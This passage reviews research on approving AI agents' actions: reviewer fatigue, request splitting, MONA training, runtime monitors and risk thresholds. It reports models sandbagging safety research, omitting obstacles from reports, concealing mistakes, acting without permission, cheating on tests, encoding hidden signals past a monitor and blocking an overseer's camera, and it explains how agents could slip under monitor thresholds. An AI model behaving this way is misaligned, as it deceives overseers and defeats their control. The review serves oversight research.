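Developers describe themselves as more careful than that. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, surveyed software practitioners, 107 of whom answered questions about permission requests. Of these, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% that they skim them and 21% that they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. But 77% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, which a dangerous command is likely to involve.

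Unlike the manager with her $10 limit, a reviewer who has stopped reading has no fixed tolerance. What she lets through depends on how closely she is paying attention, and if her attention lapses, she could lose the whole project through a single approval.

People approve things they did not ask for even when they have read the request. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of emails and travel. The agent took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task. The 34 participants who had to decide on every action approved those seven 40% of the time.

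| Action beyond the task | Participants who approved it |
|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% |

The 40% shows that an agent can extend its task a good deal by asking for one plausible extra at a time. It doesn't measure how often people approved something against their own wishes, because some travellers are glad to have extras such as insurance.

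### What a request leaves out

The guarantee for a lone veto-holder holds only if she compares whole states, but a permission prompt usually shows her only the next action. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies the raw invoices into a file called report.csv, then asks to send the file to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks ordinary, so the user can't tell from the request that sending the file would break her instruction.

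Hossain and colleagues gave 80 volunteers one of four versions of the approval screen. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, and half of the requests were harmful.

| What the reviewer saw | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
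| Exact details, the user's instructions and a full log of earlier steps | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with a statement of their combined effect | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Stating the combined effect may have helped further, but the sample was too small to be sure. After adjustment, the result was 8 percentage points better than with the plain log, with a 95% interval from 20 points better to 4 points worse. Even with the best screen, people approved about a quarter of the harmful requests. When the harm depended on a link running through several earlier steps, they approved 7 out of 30 whether they saw the log or the combined statement.

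These reviewers could rely on the record they saw, but an agent's log can be wrong. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) gave 12 employees of a large technology firm three tasks each to complete with Magentic-UI, an agent that carries out tasks in a web browser. One participant believed a log entry that the agent had put three items in a shopping cart, although the cart held only two. The employees could edit the agent's plan before it started, had to approve irreversible actions, and could check a summary at the end. Even so, 16 of the 31 attempts that didn't run out of time or fail for technical reasons ended with a wrong result.

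Approving the plan therefore didn't prevent mistakes in carrying it out. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also cite He and colleagues, who found that involving users in planning does not lead them to trust an agent appropriately. When people in the Magentic-UI studies accepted a wrong answer, they often explained that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. Another 12 people, using a redesigned screen, found errors faster but were not meaningfully more accurate, and they were more confident in the agent when they missed an error. Because the groups were so small, the results are better evidence of how people go wrong than of how often they do.

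Reviewers can protect themselves by being quick to refuse. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people used websites with manipulative designs and were less likely to fall for the manipulation when supervising an agent in 14 of 16 tasks. They often ended a task as soon as the agent did something unexpected, such as accepting terms and conditions without scrolling through them. But their attention narrowed, and some missed actions while looking back and forth between the agent's written plan and the screen.

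An AI reviewer can also be limited by seeing only part of the record. Anthropic's reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's own messages or what the commands returned. If the agent asks to cancel a particular job, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent found the job's number in a list or made it up. Anthropic leaves out the results because they might contain instructions planted by an attacker. When it added the results and the agent's messages, the reviewer also did worse on a test of actions that went further than users wanted. Ghafouri's judges of clinical agents, by contrast, did much better when they could see what the records system had returned, so which information helps a reviewer probably depends on the task.

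### Refusing halfway through a change

Suppose an agent asks to rename a database field that thirty of a company's programs use. The reviewer approves, and all thirty stop working until the agent updates them. After updating eleven, the agent asks to switch off a safety check in the twelfth because the check doesn't accept the new name.

If the reviewer refuses and stops the work there, nineteen programs stay broken unless someone finishes the job by hand or reverses the renaming and the eleven updates. If either would take an afternoon, she has a reason to accept any request that she thinks will do less harm than losing an afternoon. Approving the renaming has made it harder for her to refuse now, although there was nothing wrong with the renaming.

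Half-finished work also removes the protection a lone veto-holder gets from judging each step only by its immediate result. The renaming by itself leaves the company worse off, and a reviewer who refused it for that reason could never rename anything. She has to approve it expecting later steps to make up for the loss, so she depends on what the agent does next.

Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, studied the time lost when users discover an agent's mistake late. Most of the eight people they watched supervising agents checked the work, found the error, corrected it, and had the agent redo everything after it. If an agent goes wrong at step 5 of a 30-step task and the user finds out at the end, 26 steps need redoing. In a further experiment with 48 people, checks along the way shortened tasks by 13.5% on average compared with a single check at the end, and 81%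 of participants preferred them. This shows that refusing late wastes time, but Zhou and colleagues did not test whether people approve bad steps to avoid losing that time.

The problem is more serious when the agent's actions can't be undone. Programmers can usually restore earlier versions of their files in seconds, but nobody can unsend an email, and a deleted database may be gone for good. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a request for approval gives the reviewer no control if it arrives after the agent has done something irreversible.

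A reviewer who refuses a command may also mean to rule out the whole approach, while the agent assumes she ruled out only that command and looks for another way to do the same thing. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems let users specify whether they are refusing one command or the whole approach. When Anthropic's AI reviewer blocks an action, it tells the agent to look for a safer path and not to work around the block. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent must turn to the user.

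### Consistent and settled wishes

None of these studies tests whether reviewers have circular preferences. Salerno and colleagues found that developers may grant a permission in an isolated test environment and refuse it elsewhere, but these choices are consistent because the same command can do more damage outside that environment. The best reason for concern is still the evidence that people and AI judges make circular choices in other settings.

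A little more evidence suggests that reviewers' wishes shift. Yan asked participants about some of the actions before the simulated day began. Among participants who decided on every action, the outcome matched their earlier preference about 75% of the time. Part of the mismatch may arise because people judge an example differently in the abstract than in the middle of a trip. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also saw people change their idea of a correct result as the agent worked. Some of these people were probably learning what they wanted, which is reasonable, but an agent that decides what they see can influence what they learn.

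An AI reviewer can treat an earlier approval as permission for something else. Anthropic tested its reviewer on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted, and the reviewer let 17% through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. In one, the user had asked the agent to "clean up" some proposed changes, and the reviewer took this to cover overwriting the project's history. In others, the user had approved a similar action before. Anthropic tried to correct this by rewording the reviewer's instructions, but found that each change did more harm than good. The reviewer can therefore become more lenient as approvals accumulate, even if the user's wishes stay the same.

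### AI supervisors that can step in once

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tested whether AI models can prevent an agent's mistakes while it is still working. The agents ran the simulated back office of an online shop, where they paid compensation for late deliveries, handled product recalls and recorded damaged stock. A program checked the result of each task exactly, down to the cent.

Five AI supervisors reviewed 87 recorded runs, of which 62 had originally failed and 25 had succeeded. Before each irreversible action, such as a refund or an email, the supervisor saw the whole run so far and the agent's proposed action. It could approve the action or replace it, but it could make only one replacement per run, and nobody told it how the run had ended. The runs had an average of 17 of these decision points.

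To score an intervention, Canale and Soulis restored the simulation to that moment, carried out the replacement action, and let the agent continue from there on its own, repeating this five times. They did the same with the agent's original action, because an agent sometimes succeeds on a second try without help. The effect of the intervention is the difference between the two success rates.

| Supervisor | Failing runs in which it stepped in | Average effect on failing runs | Successful runs in which it stepped in |
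|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59 of 62 | 45.5 points | 2 of 25 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 62 of 62 | 43.5 points | 3 of 25 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 61 of 62 | 35.5 points | 1 of 25 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 62 of 62 | 32.9 points | 8 of 25 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 62 of 62 | 30.6 points | 3 of 25 |

The supervisors stepped in on nearly every failing run and left most of the successful ones alone, so they were good at noticing that something was wrong. They were much worse at choosing when to step in and what to do. Even the best supervisor raised the success rate on failing runs by less than half.

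GPT-6.1 Sol did considerably better when Canale and Soulis showed it the same 62 failing runs in full and told it that the runs had failed. Its corrections then raised the success rate by 45.2 points. During the live runs, it tended to step in early and make the agent read something, such as a document or an order, but the agent could still make the same mistake later. The other three supervisors that took both tests showed no clear gap between the two. A model that explains failures well may therefore be a poor choice for approving steps, but the evidence for this comes from one model.

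Most of the successful runs came from an agent that had produced none of the failures, so supervisors might have recognised that agent's style instead of spotting mistakes. Canale and Soulis checked this with four of the supervisors by adding successful runs from the other agents. Supervisors who relied on style should have stepped in more often on those runs, but these four did so less often.

These supervisors had advantages over an ordinary reviewer. They saw every earlier step, and they could substitute a better action, whereas a reviewer with only a veto has to wait for the agent to propose one. The agents' mistakes were also unintentional, so the results don't show how the supervisors would cope with an agent that chose its steps to win approval.

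### Longer tasks

Longer tasks need more approvals, and AI agents are taking on much longer tasks. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a task by how long it takes a skilled professional who is new to the project, like a recent hire or a contractor (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). In November 2026, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* reported that public models could succeed half the time on tasks of up to 27 hours.

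METR's hours don't convert directly into a number of approvals, because some tasks need many more commands than others. But suppose a long task produces 300 requests. Yan's participants took about 8 seconds per decision, and at that pace the reviewer would need 40 minutes. With the full log that Hossain and colleagues provided, the median decision took 39 seconds, and 300 decisions at that pace would take more than three hours. By the 50th request, only about one in twenty of Anthropic's testers refused a dangerous command. If the reviewer's attention declined the same way, the remaining 250 decisions would come after that point.

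A longer series gives the reviewer more chances to object. If a harmful change takes ten steps, each recognisably dangerous, and she independently has a 5% chance of refusing each one, she will approve all ten about 60% of the time, compared with 95% for a single step. Splitting up a harmful change therefore helps a proposer only if the pieces are harder to recognise than the whole, or if the reviewer has stopped looking. In practice her decisions are unlikely to be independent, since someone who approves the first step without reading it will probably approve the tenth without reading it too.

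Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) conclude in the companion report to the *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* that people cannot approve every action as agents carry out longer and more complex tasks. They want people to make decisions at selected points instead, depending on how risky and how reversible an action is. They also cite Anthropic's finding, from its safety report on the model Claude Mythos Preview, that greater autonomy makes casual oversight harder and gives users a reason to provide less of it.

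## Do AI agents order their steps to win approval?

Experiments at Google DeepMind show that AI agents can learn to take an early step because of what it lets them get away with later. Recent tests of released models show that some cheat or leave obstacles out of their reports. None of these studies directly tests whether an agent splits or orders its requests to get something a reviewer would refuse if asked for it all at once.

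### Three explanations for the same record

Suppose a company asks an agent to remove duplicates from its customer records. The agent asks to install a matching tool that an outside firm runs, then to send the tool ten records as a trial, then a thousand because ten gave poor results, and finally the rest. The reviewer approves all four requests, but she would have refused if the agent had begun by asking to send the whole database to an outside firm.

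The agent may have planned this, splitting the request because it expected her to refuse the whole. Or training may have produced the sequence without any plan. If small requests won approval more often during training, and approval led to finished tasks and higher rewards, training would have strengthened a habit of starting small, even in an agent that never predicts a refusal. The agent may also have drifted, with no aim beyond its next step. The tool worked badly on ten records, and sending more was the obvious remedy.

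An agent's requests can look the same whether it is planning around a refusal, following a trained habit, or drifting, so an investigator has to change something and see whether the requests change. If she tells the agent that the reviewer will accept the whole request, an agent with a plan should ask for everything at once, while one with a trained habit should still start small. To tell habit from drift, she can run a copy of the model saved before it was trained on rewards. A habit should be weaker in that copy, while drift should look much the same. Training can also teach an agent to plan, so evidence of a plan doesn't rule out a role for training.

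The decision may not appear in the agent's written reasoning, which seems easier to check. OpenAI's researchers noticed that their model GPT-6 Astra, when working on AI safety research, abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that did not exist or that it had caused itself. In most of these sessions, its reasoning contained no obvious decision to underperform, according to their account in thezvi's newsletter article *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. They then gave the model matched coding tasks. It met about 10% of the hidden marking criteria when they described a task as safety research, and about 16% when they described it as AI capabilities work.

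The comparison shows that the description affected the model's work, but it doesn't show why. One of the researchers, Marcus Williams, said they had no evidence of a strategy. He thought a simpler explanation was that the model found the tasks dubious and didn't want to refuse openly. Telling the model to be careful widened the gap by half, which is consistent with his explanation.

### What a reward can teach

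Developers train many agents by *reinforcement learning*, in which an agent tries different courses of action and training makes those that earn more reward more likely. Whether the agent learns to take early steps that make later ones easier depends on how far into the future a step's effects still count toward its reward.

Suppose an agent can open a task in two ways, and an overseer scores each step during training. The overseer gives 8 points to a straightforward opening, after which the agent can earn 5 more, and 6 points to an opening that sets up a shortcut, after which it can earn 10 more. If training maximises the total, the agent learns to set up the shortcut, for 16 points instead of 13. If training considers only the score for the present step, the agent learns the straightforward opening, because it scores 2 points higher and later points don't count.

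Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, built a training method on this difference. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". At step $i$ of a task with $T$ steps, ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action with the highest value of

$$r_i + \mathbb{E}\left[r_{i+1} + \dots + r_T\right],$$

the present reward plus the expected later ones, which some versions discount. MONA favours the action with the highest value of

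$$r_i^I + r_i^A.$$

Here $r_i^I$ is the immediate reward and $r_i^A$ is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what the action leads to. A MONA agent can still complete long tasks, because the overseer gives high scores to steps that look useful for later. But the agent learns only plans whose steps make sense to the overseer.

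Steering usually involves a proposer who looks ahead and a veto-holder who may not. MONA makes the proposer myopic and leaves the foresight to an overseer. However, this overseer scores steps during training, whereas a reviewer with a veto allows or refuses actions while the agent is working.

### Easy tests, coded summaries and a blocked camera

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training in three settings, giving both methods the same feedback. They looked for *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an agent earns a high reward through an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps working together.

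In the first setting, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another AI model scored the tests on whether they were valid and correct, but not on whether they covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, the agent learned to write correct but trivial tests, followed by poor code that passed them. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on a separate set of thorough tests. The MONA agent received less measured reward but wrote better code. Both agents tried writing trivial tests during training, but only ordinary training reinforced this behavior.

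In the second setting, the agent rewrote loan applications to remove each applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected each application based only on the rewritten text. A second model penalised any mention of nationality. Farquhar and colleagues constructed the data so that an applicant's cash flow indicated the right decision 70% of the time, and nationality always did.

With ordinary training, the agent learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summary. In one pair of applications that differed only in nationality, the applicant earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. The agent credited the Welsh applicant with a very low debt-to-income ratio, but warned that the English one had very little disposable income. When the experimenters switched only the nationalities, the ordinarily trained agent's score fell sharply, while the MONA agent's barely changed. The MONA agent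 did about as well as possible without using nationality.

The third setting, Camera Dropbox, was a small grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent was supposed to push one box into the hole. It earned 1 point for each box and lost 0.01 for each move, and the task ended once the camera detected a box going in. An agent that looked far enough ahead learned to block the camera's view first and then push in both boxes. This raised its score, because ten extra moves lost it only 0.1 points and the second box earned it 1. The MONA agent did not block the camera.

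These experiments are good evidence that rewarding results can teach an agent to take a step purely for what it makes possible. They are weaker evidence about how agents order their steps, because the experimenters fixed the order in the programming and loan settings, and only the grid agent chose what to do first. Nobody could refuse a step in any of the three settings, so the agents never had to work out which requests would be approved.

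### What MONA leaves unsolved

MONA works only if the overseer's approval does not depend on results. In a variant of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues scored each summary by how well a fixed model did when it used the summary to make the loan decision. The agent again learned to signal nationality through tone, because the fixed model responded to the signal. This scoring method restored the incentive to set up a later step, even though training still optimized only one step at a time.

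MONA also has a drawback, since an agent cannot learn a good strategy that its overseer does not recognize as good. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 by the Go program AlphaGo in a 2016 game against Lee Sedol. The move baffled top players at first and turned out to be brilliant, but a human overseer would probably have given it a low score. Because of this drawback, the researchers did not recommend MONA for the systems of January 2025 and advised developers to improve monitoring first. Agents have since taken on much longer tasks.

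A MONA agent can still cheat within a single step. In the programming setting, it could write code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers. It also has an incentive to make its current step look better to the overseer than it is.

MONA also doesn't remove the incentive to exploit a veto-holder's tolerance. Suppose the cleaning company's negotiating agent earns a reward for every price rise. Even if it is trained to optimise only one step ahead, it has a reason to ask for another $9 each month, because each rise is rewarded immediately. Only an overseer who penalises the agent for the accumulated increase can stop it. A proposer facing a majority committee doesn't need foresight either, because at each vote she can choose the improvement she likes best among those the committee would accept. MONA matters most for steps that benefit the agent only later, such as getting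 the manager to send the rival cleaners away so that she has no good alternative to accepting the next demand.

Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tested approval from an imperfect judge by replacing the exact approval scores with predictions from small trained models. The best resulting agent never exploited the blocked camera, but it did the intended task in only 11.9% of runs. In the data that accompanied the original study, the MONA agent also never exploited the camera, and it did the task in 99.9% of runs. An ordinary agent exploited the camera in 91.5% of runs and did the task in 7.7%.

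Heath's result is weak evidence that imperfect approval is safe. The agent trained for 1,536 steps, against about a million in the original experiment, so it had hardly learned to push a box into a hole. It may not have had time to discover the camera trick.

In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 leading models multi-step tasks with tempting shortcuts, such as skipping a check or tampering with the code that evaluates the work. Some tasks form chains, with longer chains standing in for longer jobs. This design can show how cheating varies with the length of the work, but an agent doesn't need anyone's approval to take these shortcuts.

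### Obstacles missing from reports

A reviewer who relies on an agent's reports can misjudge the status quo if the agent leaves something out. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, released in November 2026, behaved about as well as GPT-6 Astra in most of the company's alignment tests but were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work, according to the system card passage quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

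If an agent can't find a file it needs and doesn't say so, the reviewer may approve the next step because she believes the last one worked. An agent could use such omissions to lead her to an outcome she would reject outright. But the tests examined agents' reports on their work, not their requests for permission, and an agent might omit an obstacle merely because training had favoured reports that made the work look complete. The finding therefore doesn't show that the models chose which steps to propose, or when, to win approval.

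OpenAI had already cancelled the release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that, in testing, the model sometimes went ahead without asking the user for permission and did not accurately disclose what it had done. This is a different danger from ordering steps to win approval, because the agent acts without seeking approval.

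Some conduct that OpenAI disclosed comes closer to preparing a later step. During a long task, a model may summarise its progress and then continue from the summary. Tom's Hardware's *Unreleased OpenAI Astra model added terrifying rogue additional instructions to its remit* describes tests in which models added instructions to their summaries to conceal mistakes or misconduct. In one case, the instruction was to conceal that the model had invented missing historical data. Such an instruction can shape what the model tells people later, but the model wrote it for its own use, so it is not a request arranged to get past a reviewer.

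### How widely cheating rates differ

In December 2026, the safety company Gray Swan launched a public tracker that includes a test of how often agents cheat by exploiting a loophole instead of doing the task. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports cheating rates across 25 scenarios.

| Model | Cheating rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
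| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that Gray Swan thinks agents often learn to cheat in training, because a trick that gets past a check can earn the same reward as real work. The wide spread between models fits that explanation and suggests that developers can do a lot about cheating. It doesn't prove the explanation, since the models differ in many other ways.

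The rates also depend heavily on the test. On CheatBench, a benchmark from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest cheating rate of any model, 11%, and the next lowest was 39%, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. A low rate can still matter in a long task. If an agent had a 0.8% chance of cheating at each of 100 independent opportunities like those in Gray Swan's scenarios, it would have a 55% chance of cheating at least once.

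A reviewer's approval is also a kind of check, so an agent that has learned to satisfy checks without doing the work might learn to word and time its requests to get them approved. Neither benchmark measures this, and an agent with a high cheating rate may do all its cheating in single steps.

To plan around a refusal, an agent must also recognise what the reviewer would refuse. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, examined whether models broke the rules of its cybersecurity tests without being prompted to cheat. All five leading models did, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, and when asked afterwards, they called their behaviour wrong less than half the time. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions and then carried them out, while Claude Mythos Preview recognised the rules but made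 exceptions. These models could therefore identify a prohibition and act against it, but they did so without first dividing the prohibited action into acceptable steps.

### What a direct test would need

A direct test would give an agent a task whose easiest solution requires a permission that the reviewer refuses whenever the agent asks for it outright. The agent would also have a slower, acceptable route, and it would decide how many requests to make and in what order. The experimenters would tell some agents what the reviewer refuses and tell others that she will accept anything. If the agents that expected a refusal split their requests much more often, that would be good evidence of planning.

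A reassuring result would be harder to interpret, because recent models often recognise that they are in a test. Transformer reports that Apollo Research, which evaluated GPT-6 Astra before its release, concluded for this reason that the model's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment either way. GPT-6.2 Astra showed even more signs of recognising tests. An agent might ask openly for the whole permission only because it suspected a test, or split its requests because it took the exercise for a puzzle in which it was supposed to get past the reviewer. The experimenters would therefore have to make the task look like ordinary work.

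## Which approval rules prevent it?

A reviewer sees the same record whether an agent plans its sequence of requests, follows a trained habit or drifts, so she needs rules that protect her in all three cases. Developers can train an agent to look only one step ahead, but a reviewer usually has no control over training. She can still change what she approves, when she approves it and what she compares it with.

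### A last decision against the starting state

The simplest rule adds a decision after the last proposal, when the veto-holder compares the final outcome with the starting state and keeps whichever she prefers. The series can then end only in the starting state or in an outcome she has just chosen over it.

This argument holds whatever happened in the steps in between, even if she accepted losses, judged each clause alone or kept returning to the same options. After 100 laps of the three cleaning contracts, the manager would have to choose between the same contract at $1,800 and at $2,800. If she overlooks any loss up to $t$, she can lose at most $t$ in total, however many steps there were.

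Legislatures often work this way. Horan (2021), in *Agendas in legislative decision-making*, gives an example from the US Congress in which members vote on one amendment to a bill, then on a rival amendment if the first fails, and finally on whether the resulting bill should replace existing law. Feld and colleagues point out that if the starting state enters the voting last, a proposer cannot get any outcome that loses to it, whether the voters are myopic or farsighted. On the committee of three, only y beats z, so the best she can get is y, her third choice, whereas without this rule she got w, her favourite.

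The last vote has to compare the final proposal with the starting state. In the legislature that Ali and colleagues study, the last vote instead compares the final proposal with whatever the earlier votes produced, which is how the proposer gets w. Some bodies rarely hold a final vote at all. The European Union's Council of Ministers reaches more than 80% of its decisions without one, according to Anesi and Seidmann (2014).

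The rule also fails if nobody can restore the starting state, for instance after an agent has sent fifty emails. A programmer can avoid some of these cases by having the agent work on a copy of the files. The rule doesn't fully deal with changing preferences either, since the manager may have come to like the final contract by the time she makes the comparison. She can guard against this by writing down at the start what she would refuse.

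An all-or-nothing vote creates its own problem, which political scientists call the *killer amendment*. Suppose a majority prefers a bill to existing law and prefers an amended version to the bill, but also prefers existing law to the amended version. The amendment passes, and the final vote then defeats a bill that would have become law without the amendment. The bill's supporters can prevent this by voting against an amendment they like, but some won't because they fear they couldn't explain the vote to their constituents. *In Search of Killer Amendments in the Modern Congress*, by Finocchiaro and Jenkins, found only five likely cases in US House votes from 1953 to 2004. Such cases are hard to confirm because legislators rarely vote directly between the original bill and existing law.

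A careless veto-holder can lose a beneficial change in the same way. If the manager accepts both advance payment and the damage cap, and then has to choose between the final version and the original draft, she takes the draft and gives up the $60 a month that the first change alone was worth to her. She would do better if she could return to any earlier version, which is easy if someone has saved them all.

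### A fixed baseline and a running limit

A comparison at the end comes too late if the harm is irreversible. The veto-holder can act sooner if she keeps a running total of her losses since the starting state and refuses any proposal that would push the total past a limit.

Suppose the veto-holder's tolerance is 2 per proposal and her limit is 10 in total. If each proposal makes her worse off by 2, she accepts five and refuses the sixth, which would bring the total to 12. If each makes her worse off by 0.5, she accepts twenty and refuses the twenty-first. Her total loss stops at 10 in both cases, so the proposer gains nothing by splitting the change into smaller steps.

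The limit caps the damage, but it still allows some outcomes that she would have rejected outright. She would have refused a single proposal that left her 10 worse off, since she tolerates a loss of only 2. Lowering the limit to 2 would solve this, but it would also block useful work that makes things worse before it makes them better, like renaming the database field. She can instead allow a loss of 10 along the way and still require the final outcome to pass a direct comparison with the start.

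How much a veto-holder can lose depends on where she sets the baseline. Suppose she will accept a total loss of up to 10, the first proposal gains her 30, and every later one costs her 2. If she measures from the start, she reaches her limit only after twenty later steps, when she has lost the whole gain and 10 more. If the baseline instead rises with each improvement and never falls, she stops after five later steps and keeps a gain of 20. US law uses a fixed baseline for planned updates to medical devices, comparing them with the version the regulator first cleared.

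She also has to measure the total loss by comparing the present state directly with the baseline, because adding up only the losses she notices would leave out the rest. This comparison is easy for a price but hard for something like the safety of a design.

A limit that resets is only a larger tolerance, because spending can still add up across periods. The purchasing agent with a cap of $250 a day can spend $7,500 in thirty days without breaking it. Kurady and colleagues warn that a total can also be wrong when one buyer appears under several names or accounts. An agent with two accounts could make two $90 purchases from each and spend $360 in a day, while each account showed only $180, which is under the cap.

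### Approving the whole plan

A reviewer can refuse most cheaply before the work begins. Under whole-plan approval, she sees all the steps and the outcome they should lead to, compares that outcome with the starting state, and accepts or refuses the whole. If she judges it correctly and the agent then does exactly what she approved, she cannot end with an outcome she would have rejected outright. She also decides by the wishes she has at the outset, so nothing that happens along the way can lower her standards. (She could also keep later refusals cheap by turning down welcome steps that would weaken her position, but she would lose those improvements.)

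In the example of the renamed database field, the plan would show the renaming and the thirty updates together, so the reviewer would not have to approve a harmful-looking first step and trust the agent to make up for it. But when the agent found a safety check in the way at the twelfth program, it would need to change the plan, and the reviewer would need to decide again.

If the agent needs new approval for every altered command, the veto-holder is back to approving steps one by one, but if it needs approval only for a new goal, it can do almost anything in pursuit of the old one. A sensible compromise is for the agent to ask again before it uses new data or systems, does something irreversible, or sends information somewhere new.

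The veto-holder should also compare each revised plan with both the starting state and the plan she first approved. If she compares it only with the previous version, the proposer can lead her from plan to plan just as the assistant led the manager from contract to contract. Because refusing a revision can leave a job half done, the original plan should include steps for the agent to restore the starting state.

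Plans with branches are harder to judge. A plan with five points where the agent may go one of two ways can have 32 endings, and the reviewer has to find every one acceptable. Branches also help a proposer who faces a committee. In the example, a single list of proposals fixed in advance could get her no further than x. Ali and colleagues show that she can reach any plan at the end of a chain of majority votes, including w, if she can commit in advance to a different next proposal for each vote's result.

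A good plan also protects her only if the agent carries it out properly, which Magentic-UI often failed to do.

### Checks on the trajectory

A program can watch for broken limits and departures from the plan at every step without getting tired. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, set out a formal scheme for this. Before each action, the program applies a set of policies. Each policy $j$ is a function

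$$\pi_j(A, P_i, s^*, \Sigma) \to [0,1],$$

which gives the probability that the action would break that policy. Here $A$ is the agent, $P_i$ is its path so far (the first $i$ steps and their results), $s^*$ is the action it proposes, and $\Sigma$ is a shared record covering all of the organisation's agents. A list of permitted tools uses only $A$ and the type of action. It cannot enforce a rule that depends on what the agent did earlier.

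One of their policies scores sending data out of the organisation by the sensitivity of the most sensitive data the agent has accessed, as a share of the maximum. The same email therefore scores 0 if the agent has accessed only public data and 1 if it has accessed a file of maximum sensitivity.

The program combines the policies into one score for the step,

$$v_i = 1 - \prod_j (1 - \pi_j),$$

and then lets the action through, pauses it for a hint or a person's approval, or stops the task. The formula gives the exact chance of at least one violation only if the policies' risks are independent. Many faint suspicions can also add up to a strong one. If twenty policies each give 5%, the combined score is 64%, so the program might stop an action that no single policy would have stopped.

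Two details of the scheme would leave gaps if a company adopted them literally. The example approval policy lets a high-risk agent act outside the organisation once a human has approved any step on its path. A reviewer who approved a harmless email at step 3 would also clear a harmful one at step 30. The organisation's overall risk budget counts only the score at the last step of each task. If the program let an agent email confidential data and the agent then closed a file as its last step, the task could count as safe.

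Kaptein and colleagues present no experiments, and all three are affiliated with Kyvvu, a company building such a system. They acknowledge that their scheme assumes agents do not plan around it. An agent that knew its own scores could learn to keep each step below the threshold while working towards a forbidden outcome. They suggest scoring a simulated continuation of the path as well as the next action, but leave open whether this can be made reliable.

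A policy also has to address the particular way in which correct steps add up to a violation. Kurady and colleagues match a different repair to each way this can happen.

| What went wrong | Repair |
|---|---|
| Several steps each removed an irregularity, so an insurance application escaped senior review | Recount the irregularities from the original evidence |
| The check on past losses ran before the last document arrived | Repeat the check on the final total before the insurer commits itself |
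| Nothing checked the day's total spending | Add a check that keeps a running total |
| A chain of summaries lost the facts that mattered | Decide again from the original application |

If a step deletes evidence instead of marking it as resolved, no later check can recount it. If an AI model does the recount and reasons like the model that made the first judgement, it may repeat the same mistake. Deciding again from the original application can take nearly as much work as handling the case without automation.

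Checks like these need a threshold for stepping in. Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *ToolChain-CRC*, choose one with a statistical guarantee. Their method gives each step $j$ of a run a risk score $S_j$ between 0 and 1 and combines the scores into

$$1 - \prod_j (1 - S_j).$$

Fifty steps that score 0.02 each have a combined score of 0.64, so small risks accumulate much as losses do under a running limit. The system accepts the run if the combined score is at most a threshold $\lambda$. Otherwise it tries again, stops or asks a person.

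To set $\lambda$, a developer takes $n$ past runs, knowing which of them failed, and picks the highest threshold for which

$$\frac{1 + \text{number of failed runs accepted}}{n+1} \le \alpha,$$

where $\alpha$ is the target risk. With 99 past runs and a target of 0.08, the threshold may let through at most seven failures. The chance that the next run fails and still gets through is then at most $\alpha$, apart from a small error that comes from trying only some thresholds. This requires the runs to be *exchangeable*, which means roughly that the new run could just as well have been one of the old ones. The steps within a run may depend on one another in any way.

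Opoku and Banahene tested the method on an agent that looked up passages and used a counting tool. They made the tasks harder halfway through. The target was again 0.08.

| Rule | Risk after the change | Tasks in which it stepped in |
|---|---|---|
| Looks only at the final answer | 0.355 | 56% |
| Looks at the whole trajectory, with a fixed threshold | 0.229 | not given here |
| Looks at the whole trajectory and adapts to the change | 0.055 | 86% |

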